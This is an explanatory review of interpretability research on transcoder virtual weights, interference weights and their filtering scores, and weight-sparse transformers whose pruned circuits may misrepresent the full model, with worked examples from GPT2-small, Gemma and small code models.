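The researchers then looked at the text that activated the feature. The strongest examples were semicolons in parenthetical citations, as they had hypothesized. Some weaker examples were semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, so the hypothesis was too narrow.

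The researchers used prompts to find the starting point, the contributing features and the positions where those features were active, and used the weights to determine what each feature meant. Without a prompt, they would have had to guess which of the many features with a positive weight into feature 355 tend to occur together, and in what order.

The rule against seeing tokens was also weaker than it sounds, because many layer 0 features respond to a single token and its variants. Learning that a semicolon feature is active at token 37, for example, is almost the same as reading the token.

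The paper reports nine blind studies, some with stricter limits on what the researchers could take from a prompt. The main text reports six of these restricted studies, but the appendix table lists seven. Of those seven, four ended in a correct hypothesis, one in a mostly correct one, and two in failure.

Features that depend on a wider context seem to be harder to work out. In one blind study, the researchers failed to work out that a feature fires on economic statistics until they looked at its top examples. In another, on a feature that mostly fires on the word "caught", the search missed part of the computation, which can happen because it keeps only the k largest paths at each stage. The studies show that the method can work, but the same people formed and judged the hypotheses, and nine features from one layer of one small model are too few to give a success rate.

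### What is sparse and what is not

Transcoder training penalizes only the feature activations. The loss does not include the product d_i · e_j, and could hardly do so, because the product involves transcoders from two layers and researchers train each layer's transcoder separately.

The virtual weights are therefore the same for every input, but dense. Each GPT2-small transcoder has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million virtual weights between any two layers and about 40 billion over all 66 pairs of layers, not counting routes through attention heads. Two random directions in the model's 768-dimensional residual stream have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a virtual weight should rarely be exactly zero. Some of the small weights are interference weights, which later methods try to filter out.

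The attributions are still sparse, because most features are inactive on any given token. In one plotted example, many layer 0 features had a noticeable virtual weight into the layer 6 surname feature, but only a few contributed on a particular input. The largest contributors on that input were features 23899, 16267 and 4328, rather than the two surname features with the largest weights.

To test how well the weights predict attributions, the researchers compared two rankings of the same earlier features, one by virtual weight and one by average attribution over a dataset. For a layer 5 feature and its inputs from layer 0, the rankings shared six of their top 10 features and 22 of their top 50. For a layer 8 feature and its inputs from layer 2, they shared three of the top 10 and seven of the top 50.

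Two random lists of 50 would almost never share a feature, so the weights are informative. But a feature's average contribution also depends on how often and how strongly it fires, so a feature with a large weight that rarely fires can contribute less than one with a modest weight that fires often and strongly. In the second comparison, ranking features by weight alone would have missed most of the 50 that mattered most on real text.

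### The greater-than circuit

For their second test, Dunefsky and colleagues chose a behavior that other researchers had already studied by analyzing neurons. Given the words "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to continue with a number above 37. The earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this behavior.

The new analysis began with the recursive search on a single prompt. Consistent with the earlier account, the search found layer 10 features that receive information about the starting year through one attention head in layer 9. The researchers then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number. They ranked the layer 10 features by how much their activations varied, because a feature with the same activation for every starting year can't help the model distinguish the years.

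For the three features that varied most, they computed how strongly each possible starting year activates the feature (its de-embedding) and how strongly the feature promotes each possible ending. Broadly, the features respond to starting years in a certain range and promote later ones.

The researchers compared features with neurons by measuring how many of each it takes to reproduce the behavior. They kept the k features that varied most, set the others to zero, and recorded how much more probability the model gave to years after the starting year than to other years. They then did the same with the k neurons in layer 10 that varied most.

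With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made the model sharply worse at the task, possibly because that feature promotes all the years about equally.

The result up to that point supports the view that features describe this layer's role more compactly than neurons do. The drop also shows a weakness in ranking features by variance, which measures how much a feature responds to the year, not whether its response helps. And although de-embeddings explain what the top features do, finding those features required activations on 100 prompts.

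### Attention, approximation error and borrowed weights

All of these results take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Ge and colleagues partly explain this by breaking down the raw scores from which the head computes its pattern. The raw score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one at each position. Each pair contributes the product of its two activations and a fixed coefficient from the weights.

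They applied this to a sentence in which the word "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", GPT2-small predicts "M" with the help of a head that attends to the first "M". The largest contributions to that attention came from pairing a feature for "Web" at the current position with features for "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". This explains in terms of features why the head attends there, but each coefficient belongs to a pair of features, and there are far more pairs to search than features.

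A second limit is that virtual weights describe the transcoders exactly, but they describe the original model only as well as the transcoders imitate it. When the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs of GPT2-small with transcoders, the average loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by almost half. When they left the first and last MLPs in place, the loss was 4.06.

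A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Google's Gemma 3 4B by comparing the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it imitates. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3, where 1 means the matrices are the same up to scale and 0 means they are orthogonal. Transcoder features that closely copy a single neuron reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

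The other features also depend heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, about 9,800 of 32,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in the other. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and close to half of those were copies of neurons. In one of the two training setups, the encoder vectors of the remaining features stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In the other setup, the encoder vectors of most features that ever fire moved far from their starting values.

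These findings matter for virtual weights because if an encoder vector still resembles its random starting point, every virtual weight into that feature is partly random. Input-invariance guarantees that a connection stays the same between prompts, but not that the original model contains it. However, the test covers only small changes around each input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions any better.

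### Later uses of the method

Later researchers, including Ameisen and colleagues with their attribution graphs, have applied the factorization to models larger than GPT2-small. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on the Qwen-3 family of models. A public software library now automates the search for circuits.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied the formula to models of biological cells. It describes the transcoder features as input-invariant, which is misleading because only the weights between them are. The features' activations change with the input.

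*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applied the method to image models, using transcoders that keep only the 1,024 highest-scoring features. The formula then holds only if the target feature is one of them. A virtual weight still gives the exact effect on the target feature's score, but whether that feature is kept also depends on the scores of all the other features.

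*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to interpret features from weights. Its method, WeightLens, describes each feature without a dataset or another language model to interpret examples. It starts with the feature's de-embedding and keeps only tokens whose scores stand out by at least four standard deviations. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights into the feature and adds the tokens from their descriptions. Finally, it runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature.

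The last step is necessary because strong weights are often noise or depend on context. It requires running the model, but only on single tokens, not a collection of texts. WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT2-small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

Where the method worked, its descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those other methods derive from a feature's activations on large datasets. They scored higher on how clearly they describe what triggers the feature, but lower on whether the feature fires only on what they describe. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the lower score to features that depend on context, which a list of tokens can't capture. Such features are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was the hardest layer to interpret from weights, even though only about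 six of its features are active on a typical token, fewer than in almost any other layer.

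## Filtering out weights that the model never uses

WeightLens has to test its candidate tokens because many of the strongest virtual weights connect a feature to unrelated tokens or features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which fires on the word "all". Its highest-scoring tokens by de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none activates it. A feature in layer 21 fires on insects that live on plants, yet one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

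Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior and exist because too many features share too few dimensions. Reading a circuit from weights alone requires a way to distinguish them from useful weights.

### Why unrelated features have large weights

The problem already appears in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Its matrix WᵀW contains 25 virtual weights. The five on the diagonal equal 1 and copy each feature to itself, which is all the model has to do. The other 20 are interference. Ten of them are 0.31 and ten are −0.81, which is nearly as large in magnitude as the weights on the diagonal.

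In a stream with more dimensions, two random directions overlap much less (typically about 0.04 in GPT2-small), but there are far more pairs. If the features of a GPT2-small transcoder pointed in random directions, the best match for a given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A researcher who ranks connections by size picks out these extremes.

A large weight between two features that never fire together doesn't affect the loss, so training does little to remove it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network on two groups of 100 features, with only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

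Ameisen and colleagues found the same difficulty in an 18-layer language model. One of its features, which they labeled "Say a game name", makes the model more likely to output the name of a game. Many of the features connected to it by its largest virtual weights were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

To see how common this is, they took 1,000 features from their graphs for addition problems, computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, and checked which of the connected pairs ever fired together in about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights joined pairs that never fired together. So did many large negative weights, which is less surprising because a feature that strongly suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. More tellingly, a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th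 percentile, also joined features that never fired together.

A pair might still fire together on rare text outside the sample, so the researchers treat this only as suggestive of interference.

### Restricting the features to one domain

The simplest remedy is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition by running 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and keeping the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. These form about 4 million pairs, while the 10 million features in that model's largest transcoder form tens of trillions.

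The domain is small enough that the researchers could draw a 100 × 100 grid for each feature, showing every problem on which it fires. A feature that responds to the first number appears as stripes parallel to one side of the grid, and one that responds to the sum appears as diagonal lines.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger of the two models studied, the virtual weights between these features form a circuit with three main stages. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, exactly or approximately. They feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed "sum" features, such as those for numbers ending in 5, which receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Other features track the approximate size of the answer in parallel.

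The middle stage is there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature's pre-activation h is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

With a firing threshold of zero, if the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature therefore also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, and cannot be a general detector for sums of 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide.

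Most edges in the restricted graph made sense in terms of the grids at each end, without further filtering. This is the clearest success so far in reading a circuit from virtual weights, and it covers all 10,000 problems. But the researchers used prompts to choose the features, so the circuit describes addition only in the format of those prompts. It also helped that they could list every problem in the domain, which would be impossible for, say, the requests a model should refuse. Even with addition, the researchers mislabeled several features when they looked only at ordinary text.

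### Weighting connections by co-activation

The second remedy keeps all the features but scales each virtual weight by how often, and how strongly, the two features fire together. Let V_ij be the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, let a_i and a_j be their activations, and let E[·] be the average over all tokens in a dataset. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i × 1(a_j > 0)]

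where 1(a_j > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average attribution from i to j along the direct route, counting only tokens on which j fires. Dunefsky and colleagues had computed a similar average to compare with the raw weights in GPT2-small.

Weak activations are often harder to interpret than strong ones, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

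TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i × a_j] / E[a_j]

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens and the target is active on ten of them, with an activation of 9 on five "strong" tokens and 1 on five "weak" ones. The average of a_j is then 0.05. Five possible source features get these scores:

| Source | Virtual weight | Where the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Only where the target is inactive | 0 | 0 |
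| B | 0.5 | Activation 4 on the strong tokens | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.5 | Activation 4 on the weak tokens | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | Activation 20 on all ten tokens | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| E | −2.0 | Activation 4 on 100 tokens where the target is inactive | 0 | 0 |

Both scores discard A, even though it has the largest positive weight. B and C have the same ERA, but B's TWERA is nine times C's because B is active where the target is strong.

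When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable. Many unrelated features dropped out, while another "Say a game name" feature and an ultimate frisbee feature, which already had some of the largest raw weights, stayed near the top.

The example also shows a problem with both scores. D ranks first because it is so active, even though its weight is a twentieth of A's. The researchers saw this in the 18-layer model, where many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA. Besides removing interference, the score changes which connections count as important, based on statistics from the dataset.

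Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA makes the choice of which virtual weights to show depend on the dataset, even though the weights themselves hold for every input. If a dataset contains no French, every connection that operates only in French scores zero, and a researcher who filters by that score will leave those connections out of the circuit.

Their own filter selects unusually large weights and then checks single tokens. This avoids the need for a dataset but introduces a different error. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on Python code that draws plots. It receives a strong connection from a layer 2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", which looks like a sensible part of the circuit. But the layer 3 feature doesn't fire on those words when they appear alone, so the check rejects them. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether the connection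 is meaningful without running the model on longer inputs.

Inhibition is a more serious problem for co-activation scores. In the table, E contributes −8 to the target on each of 100 tokens, and may be the only reason the target stays inactive there. Its ERA and TWERA are both zero because the two features never fire together. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the more likely both scores are to be zero. Ameisen and colleagues had already found that single-prompt graphs miss inhibition, since their graphs omitted the suppressed "can't answer" features. They note that a global circuit still misses it if the filter relies on features occurring together.

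### Interference weights in a toy model

In a real language model, nobody knows in advance which weights are interference, so it is hard to check whether a filter has removed the right ones. Olah and colleagues therefore use the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and then recovers it. They treat it as a very simple circuit that copies each feature to itself. The true circuit is known, and the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW.

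With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the weights that copy features are mostly large, and the interference weights form a wide band around zero. In two training runs from different random starting points, the copying weights were large and positive, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to logits in two language models, which makes interference a plausible explanation there too.

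A researcher could separate most of the real weights in that toy network by size, but in real models the sizes of real and interference weights overlap. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a sparse random circuit, y = ReLU(Ax + v), with 128 features represented in 16 dimensions. Some real weights in this network were smaller than some interference weights, so no cutoff on size could separate them.

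One definition of interference is the difference between an observed weight and the ideal weight, which is the one the network would have if it had enough dimensions. Under this definition, a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. Another definition is based on how the loss changes when one weight is removed at a time. A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

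Both take a great deal of computation when there are many features, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which makes hundreds of trillions of pairs. On the toy network, Olah and colleagues tested some scores that take less computation: the raw weight, the expected attribution, the target-weighted attribution, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

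The scores that take little compute did not find all the real weights without also selecting many others. They looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss the selected weights accounted for, because missing a weight that barely matters then lowers the result only slightly. This is probably the better test for someone who wants to understand a circuit, but it makes the boundary between real and interference weights a matter of degree.

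Compressed sensing may not be able to undo this compression. It can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than the vector has entries, but it requires the compression to be linear, and the compression of superposed weights may not be. Suppose a model must double two features that it stores as opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the model's weight is not the sum of the weights it represents.

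Olah and colleagues also ask whether interference matters for safety. One hypothesis is that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model fail, so work on those presumably has to account for it. The researchers think alignment work can probably mostly ignore interference, because training does not favor these weights. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say global circuit analysis may depend on the answer.

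### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

The toy networks only imitate circuits that their designers chose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization step, so the products of its weight matrices are exact for every input.

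The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Each input unit is one of the 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 in all. The expansion produces about 331 million virtual weights in six families:

| From | To | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | 21 million |
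| Token or position | Feature | 21 million |
| Feature | Logit | 17 million |
| Token or position, through one of four heads | Logit | 84 million |
| Token or position, through one of four heads | Feature | 84 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score in one of four heads | 105 million |

This expansion includes the weights that determine where the heads attend, unlike the circuits in the previous section. The researchers add the transcoder's error back separately, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original.

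They then score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let a be the list of the weight's attributions to the logits. Then

effectiveness = ½ × E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the attributions when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. It comes from the Fisher information, which approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

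For a weight w that affects only one logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. The factor p_j (1 − p_j) is close to zero when the model already considers the token nearly impossible or nearly certain. Take a weight of 3 into a token with probability 0.001 and a weight of 1 into a token with probability 0.3, both with a source activation of 1. Their effectiveness on that token position is about 0.0045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight is more than 20 times as effective.

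Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into one logit, the change at a single position is

change in loss = ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)

In the same example, suppose the first token is never correct and the second is correct 30% of the time. The first weight then has a helpfulness of about −0.001, and the second about +0.09. Helpfulness is a direct answer to the question, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the average takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every virtual weight over 537 million tokens, but for the model as a whole they could measure helpfulness only on samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

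### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts the token "E", although no single path through the model would predict it. The direct path from the current token and position most favors " Mrs", the attention path most favors "ely", and the MLP path most favors "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths favor to some extent.

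The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight persists because other paths almost always keep "utions" improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top places and moves "E" up to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

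This example is good evidence because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. Its two units are tokens, so a badly learned feature can't have caused the strange connection.

The largest weights are sometimes informative even without filtering. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, they already point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, and filtering hardly changes the list. In other cases, filtering by effectiveness isn't enough. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest raw weights point to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

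A fourth feature, which fires on line breaks inside blocks of code declarations, shows that effectiveness can pick out inhibitory weights. Its most effective weights are the line break's own weight and some strongly negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies about the same input for line breaks and other whitespace in code, and the negative weights keep the feature off for the other whitespace. The largest positive inputs come from position weights, but they don't show that the feature depends on position, because position also reaches it through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel.

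ERA would give those negative weights no credit for the tokens on which they keep the feature off. Turner and colleagues avoid this by removing the weight, recomputing the feature's activation and taking the difference. This also detects when a feature would have switched on without the weight, much as Li's remedy did for attribution graphs. They say this measure, effectiveness, is quite similar to ERA and TWERA in most other respects, and they don't expect much from refining it further.

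### How many weights remain

Removing ineffective weights raises the loss surprisingly little at first. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. The full model's loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all the tokens.

| Weights removed | Weights remaining | Increase in loss |
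|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model can lose 85% of its virtual weights and keep nearly 99% of its improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first does much worse. But the remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is close to the original model's parameter count, performance suffered badly.

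A better score might find a smaller set. To estimate how much smaller the set could be, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, which would correspond to about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of the estimates are too uncertain to establish their sign, but the share of clearly helpful weights is still in the tens of percent.

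That standard is very strict because it keeps every weight that helps at all. The most helpful 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the summed positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Pruning by effectiveness already gets close to the second figure with little harm to performance, so Turner and colleagues doubt that any other score would do much better.

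The first figure is more encouraging. Eight million weights is less than three times the size of the original model, which might be acceptable if each were easy to interpret. But 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights, which is few for an estimate of the most important ones. The sums also treat each weight separately, although removing many at once can have effects that removing one does not. For example, the position weights of the line-break feature make two contributions that balance each other. Removing only one would disturb that balance, so each may look useful even if the feature would work as well without either.

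Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary for reading global circuits but not sufficient. The "utions" weight supports the claim of necessity for circuits meant to cover all inputs, since a reader who trusted the largest weight would be wrong. For a narrow domain, selecting features was enough in the addition study, with no filter on individual weights. The evidence that identifying interference weights is not sufficient comes from one tiny model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped and whose transcoder has several polysemantic features. Better features or a better-trained model might need fewer weights.

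The researchers suspect that the real obstacle is the choice of units. If each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely, describing this with tokens as units takes a million weights. All of them are helpful, so no filter should remove them. With one extra unit for "a word has just ended" and another for "a word begins", the same computation takes 2,000 connections between the tokens and these units, plus one weight between the two units, which makes the description about 500 times smaller.

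Nobody has yet found units that do this for a whole language model. Turner and colleagues suggest using their scores to recognize such units, which should let a researcher discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. Another option is to train the units to be sparsely connected, as *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* does by making each feature depend on only a few earlier ones.

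## Training for sparse static weights

Filtering starts from a model with dense connections. Training can instead force most connections to be exactly zero, which leaves far fewer to sort through. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a whole language model this way. Drori (2025), in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, left the original model unchanged and removed virtual weights between features that imitate it.

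### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code written by GPT-4 models. At each training step, the optimizer updates all the weights. The procedure then sets all but the largest-magnitude entries of each matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero weights. That fraction starts at 1 and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight that has been set to zero still receives updates, and it becomes nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

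The constraint also covers biases and token embeddings, but one table is deliberately left dense. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow which.

Sparse weights make the coordinates of the residual stream natural units, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero entries. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates residual channels. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

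*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by Gao, gives the main argument for the method. If neurons and residual channels are the features, sparse weights guarantee that most features are not connected, and there are no interference weights to remove. The claim about interference weights depends on each unit representing one concept. Gao and colleagues report that this is often not the case, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where a concept can be spread over several units that also do other things. A weight between two such units may serve one pair of concepts and interfere with another.

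### Finding the circuit for a task

A model with only one nonzero weight in 1,000 can still have millions of nonzero weights, so the researchers looked for the part of the model that each behavior requires. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

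For each task, they trained a mask that keeps some units and deletes the others. A deleted unit has its activation fixed at its average over the pretraining data, on every token of every prompt. The weights of the model don't change. Training adjusts only the mask, to minimize

task loss + c × (number of units kept)

where c sets the tradeoff between accuracy and size. The choice to keep or delete a unit is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The researchers then took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. They measured its size by the number of edges between the units it keeps.

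The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only a task's circuit caused performance on that task to collapse.

Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

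The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly due to hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it.

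### Closing strings and counting brackets

The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then spent about a day on each. The clearest one, which closes strings, has 12 units and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so its sign indicates the type. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron to attend to the opening quotation mark and copies the value of the second, which raises the logit of the matching quotation mark.

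In this description, the final token's query is the same for every text. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at a constant value across all the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most but not all of the query's effect on the pretraining loss.

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Three residual channels mark each opening bracket, and a head in layer 2 adds them into a single number. This head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of that number over the context. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then turns the depth into a decision, because its attention produces an output only if the depth is above a threshold.

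An average is a poor way to count, so the researchers predicted that the full model would make two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list would make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list would look flat. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 100 tokens average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so that weakness doesn't come from sparse training.

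The description of this circuit leaves out some parts, including a layer 3 head that writes to the same depth channel. The researchers removed this head and rescaled the layer 2 output to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the layer 3 output with a linear function of the layer 2 output, which raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token. Deleting the layer 3 output raised it by 0.004. Most of the layer 3 contribution is therefore redundant, but the simplified circuit still differs from the one in the model.

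The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the variable is created, one attention head copies its name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a second head attends to that token and retrieves the type.

### Reading these circuits without task data

All three circuits came from pruning on examples of a known task. Reading a circuit from weights alone would mean starting from a unit and following its edges, with no mask to show which matter. To estimate how hard this would be, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the rest of the network.

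| Circuit | Main components | All their edges | The researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | Optimistic that task data is unnecessary |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult without task data |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | Probably difficult without task data |

The string-closing circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. A person could examine all 41, which is the paper's best evidence that weights alone might be enough. But nobody in the study tried to find the circuit that way, and the researchers already knew which four components to look at. The simplified description of the bracket circuit also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so the count for that circuit leaves out another 1,217 edges.

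Following edges also requires knowing what each unit represents in all text, not just in one task. When the researchers checked the string-closing units on the pretraining data, only some responded to a single concept. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses the related problem of explaining single weights, each of which may belong to many circuits.

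Sparse weights don't make the local derivatives constant either. In the string-closing circuit, the derivative of the output with respect to the quote-type neuron is a product of fixed weights and the attention that the last token pays to the opening quotation mark. That attention depends on the other tokens. Suppose the quotation mark has a raw attention score of 5 and each of the n other tokens has a score of 0. The quotation mark's share of the attention is then

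e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

which is 0.94 with 10 other tokens and 0.43 with 200. The static weights are the same in both cases, but the derivative falls by more than half. The long-list failure has a similar cause, since each bracket's effect on the average shrinks as the context grows.

Weight sparsity provides a fixed list of possible connections, but whether and how strongly each one acts depends on the input.

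### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A mask can reproduce a behavior without revealing how the full model produces it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites earlier research in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. Those networks had learned nothing before they were masked, so selecting the mask must have created the ability.

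To test whether this happens in weight-sparse transformers, Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. The study used three tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | Match the name's gender |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | Match the first name's gender |
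| Punctuation | "why do you want that key?" | Choose a question mark or a period |

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared them with the full models and found four kinds of mismatch.

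Pruning found a small circuit even for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units reached an accuracy above 95% on this task. The real pronoun task is easier and needs about 10 units.

This can happen when units cancel each other out. Suppose one unit raises the logit of "is" by 2 after a male name and another lowers it by 2. In the full model, male names have no net effect on that logit. If the mask keeps the first unit and deletes the second, male names raise the logit by 2, a behavior the full model doesn't have even though it contains the same unit and weights.

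In a circuit for the real pronoun task, the attention didn't match the full model's. The full model has a head that attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit had no units for determining where to attend, so its version of the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the units whose values the head copied were almost inactive except on names. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to attend selectively to the name.

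Pruning also changed the meaning of some units. One unit was negative on female names in a circuit for the two-name task, but positive on male names in the full model. At the end of the sentence, another unit tracked the gender of the first name, but only after pruning.

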